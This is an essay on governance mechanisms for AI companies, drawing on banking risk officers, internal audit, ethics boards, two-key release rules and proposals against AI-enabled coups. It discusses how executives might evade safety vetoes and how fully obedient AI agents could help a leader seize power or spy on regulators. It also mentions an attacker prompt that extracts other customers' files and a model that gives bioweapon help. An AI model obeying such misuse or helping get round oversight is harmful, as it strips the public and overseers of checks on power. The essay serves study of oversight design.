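Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the standing of risk officers at large American banks in "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk" (2013). A bank scored higher on their index if, for example, its risk officer was among the five best-paid executives or its risk committee met often. Banks with high scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that shares did better during the same crisis at banks whose risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

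These results do not prove that the officers caused the difference. A bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious, and it would have avoided the worst mortgages anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each year's risk with the previous year's index. That makes it less likely that low risk led banks to appoint strong officers, but a lasting culture of caution could still explain both the strong officers and the low risk.

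Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found in "The Hazards of Expert Control" (2017) that large American banks tended to hold more of the new and risky derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. The paper suggests that the officers wanted the best return for a given amount of risk, which made derivatives attractive, and that trading managers policed themselves less once somebody else had the job. A bank might also have hired a risk officer because it planned to expand in derivatives. But the possibility that managers policed themselves less is a serious warning for AI companies, whose researchers might become less careful if they assume that a safety officer will catch their mistakes.

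Seniority does not help an officer whom the company can remove when her oversight is most needed. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer at Lehman Brothers, opposed some of the bank's growing risks. In late 2007 Lehman replaced her with its chief financial officer, and the bank collapsed in September 2008.

### Three lines of defence

Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies a risk management framework common in banking to AI companies. The researchers and product managers who build a model would be responsible for managing its risks. A separate group of risk specialists would set the methods, challenge the builders' conclusions and advise management. Internal auditors would check whether both groups were doing their jobs and report to the board.

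At banks covered by the OCC's guidelines, the auditors are independent because the board's audit committee approves the hiring, pay and removal of the chief auditor. The auditors send the committee written reports on serious problems and their root causes. They also tell the committee if the risk managers break the rules, so the company doesn't have to rely on the risk department to assess itself.

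In "AGI labs need an internal audit function" (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the company and give whistleblowers someone to talk to. OpenAI's directors needed this help in 2022, when Helen Toner had to ask for proof that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three features. An auditor could have compared the safety board's records with the company's launches and told the directors about Microsoft's test in India, though probably only after it had begun.

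Auditors examine how a company makes decisions but normally do not make them, so a chief executive could still release a model during an audit. The directors could act on the auditors' report afterwards, if they had the will. Schuett also acknowledges that audits cost money, slow people down and depend on auditors who are willing to find fault. He adds that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits he expects.

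Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, writing about banks in 2015, identified weaknesses in all three groups. Business teams earn more if they take risks, risk departments may lack independence or skill, and internal auditors can judge risks badly. They proposed treating outside auditors and regulators as a fourth line of defense. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors made a related proposal that outside auditors examine AI companies' safety and security practices at graded levels of assurance. The highest level would require deep access to secret systems, which companies may resist.

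### Ethics boards and committees with their own staff

An ethics board's power can range from none to much more than an auditor's. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. It offers options for each choice rather than a single design, and one of its questions is whether the board's decisions should bind the company.

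That choice depends heavily on the others. If a company made the opinions of a board like Axon's binding but kept the right to choose what the board saw, the chief executive could avoid an unwelcome decision by not asking the board. If members served part-time without technical staff, they might approve or refuse models without understanding them. An outside board's veto would also have to be written into the certificate of incorporation or a contract with a stockholder, whereas a committee of directors needs only a board resolution.

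A board risk committee avoids that legal problem, and giving it its own staff would address the shortage of information. The committee would hire the staff, set their pay and decide which tests they repeat. They would need access to unreleased models and enough computing power to test them. Cost is a weak objection, since ten researchers at $1 million a year each would cost about as much as Anthropic earned every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

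Finding the ten researchers would be harder. Many of the best people want to build models, and those who joined the committee's staff would gradually fall behind on the newest methods. The company could lend its own engineers for two years at a time, but an engineer who expects to return to her old manager may hesitate to embarrass him. Boeing had the same difficulty with employees who certified aircraft for the government. A mix of permanent staff and outside specialists would probably work better. Borrowed engineers could explain how the systems work but would not write the conclusions.

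### Two keys for a release

Under a two-key rule, a company may release a model only if both the chief executive and a safety officer consent. The name comes from missile crews, in which two officers had to turn their keys together. NASA already requires technical authorities to agree before a programme manager can accept a safety risk. The release must wait if the safety officer at an AI company is ill or undecided, whereas a chief executive who only had to consult her could go ahead without an answer.

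Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this kind of arrangement in "The Architecture of Economic Systems" (1986). Suppose the chief executive and the safety officer each wrongly approve a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve a dangerous model only 4 percent of the time. But if each also wrongly rejects a safe model 10 percent of the time, a safe model is rejected 19 percent of the time, because either of them can stop it.

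The result of this calculation depends mostly on how independently the two people judge. If they read the same test report, own the same shares and worry about the same rival, they will often make the same mistake, and the second key might then reduce the error only from 20 percent to 18. The rule is much more useful if the safety officer has her own tests.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model a few days before a competitor launches its own. The safety officer finds that the model sometimes gives testers useful help with a biological weapon, and she refuses to approve the launch until the engineers improve a filter and repeat the tests. The chief executive thinks the help adds little to what is already on the internet.

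The chief executive can wait for the filter, persuade the safety officer, or propose a narrower release, perhaps only to verified customers and with biology questions blocked. He might also call Tuesday's launch a "preview" and claim that it does not count as a release. To prevent this, the company can define a release as any access for people outside the testing programme and let the safety officer decide borderline cases.

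A chief executive could get around a two-key rule most easily by replacing the safety officer, so the rule needs to protect her from removal. The usual proposal is that only independent directors, who neither work for the company nor depend on its managers, may dismiss her. The rule should also forbid them to dismiss her merely for refusing a release, and it should name a deputy whom the chief executive did not choose, so that he cannot turn to his own appointee when she is away. It also matters whether the officer stays in office while her removal is disputed, as the lawsuit over Lisa Cook's dismissal from the Federal Reserve showed.

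Which directors count as independent differs greatly between companies. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would most naturally qualify. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect every director, so even a director with no business ties to the company needs his support to stay on the board.

An urgent security fix tests the rule in the opposite way. Suppose engineers discover at two on a Saturday morning that attackers have found a prompt that makes a released coding model reveal other customers' files. They could switch off the feature, tighten a filter, or install a retrained version.

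Either keyholder should be able to order the feature switched off or the filter tightened without the other's consent, because both changes give users less access to anything dangerous. The retrained version should need both keys because it could contain new faults, but deputies on call can give temporary consent after a short test. If that consent expires after 72 hours, the company cannot quietly make an emergency approval permanent. The retrained version should contain only the fix, because a chief executive under pressure might otherwise add a new capability that the safety officer has not seen.

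The harder case is a customer that cannot safely lose the model, such as a hospital that relies on it to check prescriptions. Switching it off might cause more harm than installing a hurried fix. A company could let one keyholder install the fix only for these customers, and only if the other keyholder is unreachable, and require a report to the independent directors the same day. This makes the rule less strict, but the company would probably abandon the rule in the first emergency if it forbade the obvious response.

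### When AI systems replace the staff

A release veto cannot stop an executive from misusing a powerful model inside the company. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine an extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power in a state. They worry that the leader of an AI project could command systems that outperform human experts in fields such as military strategy and cyberattack. They propose that no executive should be able to direct a company's most capable AI systems alone.

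One argument for safety officers and committees that a chief executive cannot overrule starts from the fact that even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse an order, delay it or report it, so somebody planning a crime has to find helpers who will cooperate. When Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, two senior officials refused before a third carried it out, and their refusals turned the dismissal into a national scandal within hours.

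An executive who wanted to spy on a regulator today would need help from several engineers, any of whom might object. AI agents could remove this obstacle if they were able to do the whole job and obeyed him. Agents that run on copies of the same model would tend to respond the same way, so if one complied, thousands might. They would not resign or call a journalist unless someone had trained them to resist, and an executive who controlled the training could remove that resistance.

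When employees refuse to go along with a decision, their refusal does not always protect the public. In 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless Sam Altman was brought back, which defeated the directors who were supposed to supervise him. Altman still needed the support of hundreds of people, whereas an executive whose staff were mostly AI systems could keep control of the company with the support of far fewer.

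Two people cannot approve every instruction when agents receive thousands a day, so a second person's approval would have to be limited to a short list of dangerous actions, such as using a version of the model without safeguards, changing which orders it refuses, or assigning a lot of computing power to a secret project. The system would have to record these actions in a log that neither person could alter. Engineers who administer the approval software could still bypass it, so they would need similar limits.

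Davidson and his co-authors also recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, testing them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful capabilities among several independent groups. Refusals by models would partly replace refusals by people. Safety researchers are understandably wary of giving AI systems more discretion to disobey people, although a model that refuses to take part in a coup has much less independence than one that acts on its own to prevent one.

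Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, made a less dramatic proposal in "AI Behind Closed Doors" (2025). They suggested that companies create a team and an oversight board for their internal use of advanced models. Such a board could have examined OpenAI's decision to resume its cyberattack tests shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The objections

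The proposals differ in how badly they suffer from the usual objections to vetoes.

| Proposal | Deadlock | Emergencies | Responsibility | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-style risk officer | None; the chief executive decides | No delay | The chief executive's, with her objection on record | Works with executives daily, but directors control her job |
| Internal audit | None | No delay | Management's | Depends on the audit committee |
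| Ethics board with binding decisions | Lasts until the board or the company gives way | Slow unless some members are on call | Spread over many members | The company may choose the members |
| Risk committee with its own staff | The full board can end it | Slow; directors work part-time | The directors' | Staff may want jobs in the company |
| Two-key release | One refusal is enough | Fast only with deputies and exceptions | Shared by two named people | One officer is the only target |
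| Removal only by independent directors | A poor officer may stay for months | No effect | The directors answer for keeping her | Directors may be close to the chief executive |
| Two-person command of AI systems | Stops the sensitive actions on the list | Either person must be able to stop a system | Shared, with a log | Two allies can defeat it |

A deadlock over a release can be expensive, but it is less harmful than most because the company can go on selling its existing models. A safety officer could also exploit her veto, for example by withholding consent until she gets a larger budget. The company can require her to give written reasons limited to safety and let the independent directors settle the dispute after a fixed period. But if they can approve the release without her after two weeks, she can only delay it for two weeks, and the company should not advertise that power as a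 veto.

Delay could also be dangerous if criminals are already using a rival's model for cyberattacks and the withheld model would help defenders. A company can reduce this danger by giving the model to selected defenders first, with temporary consent. The safety officer would still have to judge which danger is greater, and she has a reason to be too cautious. People may blame her for a disaster after a release she approved, but they rarely learn about the attacks that an earlier release would have prevented.

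Committees can make it easier to avoid blame. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained in October 2026 that the Fed's committees for supervising banks "became a source for plausible deniability" (The Standard, *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*). She thought they had discouraged examiners from acting promptly. Her criticism applies most to large ethics boards, where members can blame the collective vote. Two keyholders can't avoid blame as easily, but each may sign carelessly because the other has to sign too. They should therefore record their decisions and reasons separately, before either sees the other's.

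An overseer is captured when she comes to serve the people she oversees. A safety officer who owns company shares and expects to work in the industry for another twenty years has reasons to please the chief executive even if nobody threatens her. Fixed pay, a single term and a ban on holding the company's shares would weaken these pressures. Protection from dismissal is riskier, because it also protects an officer whom the executives have already won over. The independent directors should therefore be able to remove an officer for approving models carelessly, but not for refusing to approve one.

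Drift towards profit threatens every proposal because it can change who holds a veto, and the rules that support it, without any open dispute. In a 2017 article on shareholders, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for a process that can happen in takeovers. A bidder who plans to abandon a company's costly good behaviour can offer slightly more than the shares are worth. Each small shareholder sells because her refusal would hardly affect the outcome, so the good behaviour ends even if most of them valued it.

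"Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) applies this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and questions whether their unusual structures would prevent such drift. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, had raised similar doubts in *Harvard Business Review* shortly after the crisis at OpenAI. The best reply is that a company can block the route Hart and Zingales described. Nobody can buy Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general prevent it from simply abolishing its safety committee.

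A company can also weaken its safety commitments without a takeover. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026, eight months before it published its share prospectus, and no bidder or stockholder vote forced it to. Its managers may have had good reasons, but competition also gave them a strong motive. A company could slow such changes by giving six months' public notice before it weakens a safety officer's powers. Employees, regulators and independent directors would then have time to object, and any release in those six months would still need the officer's consent.
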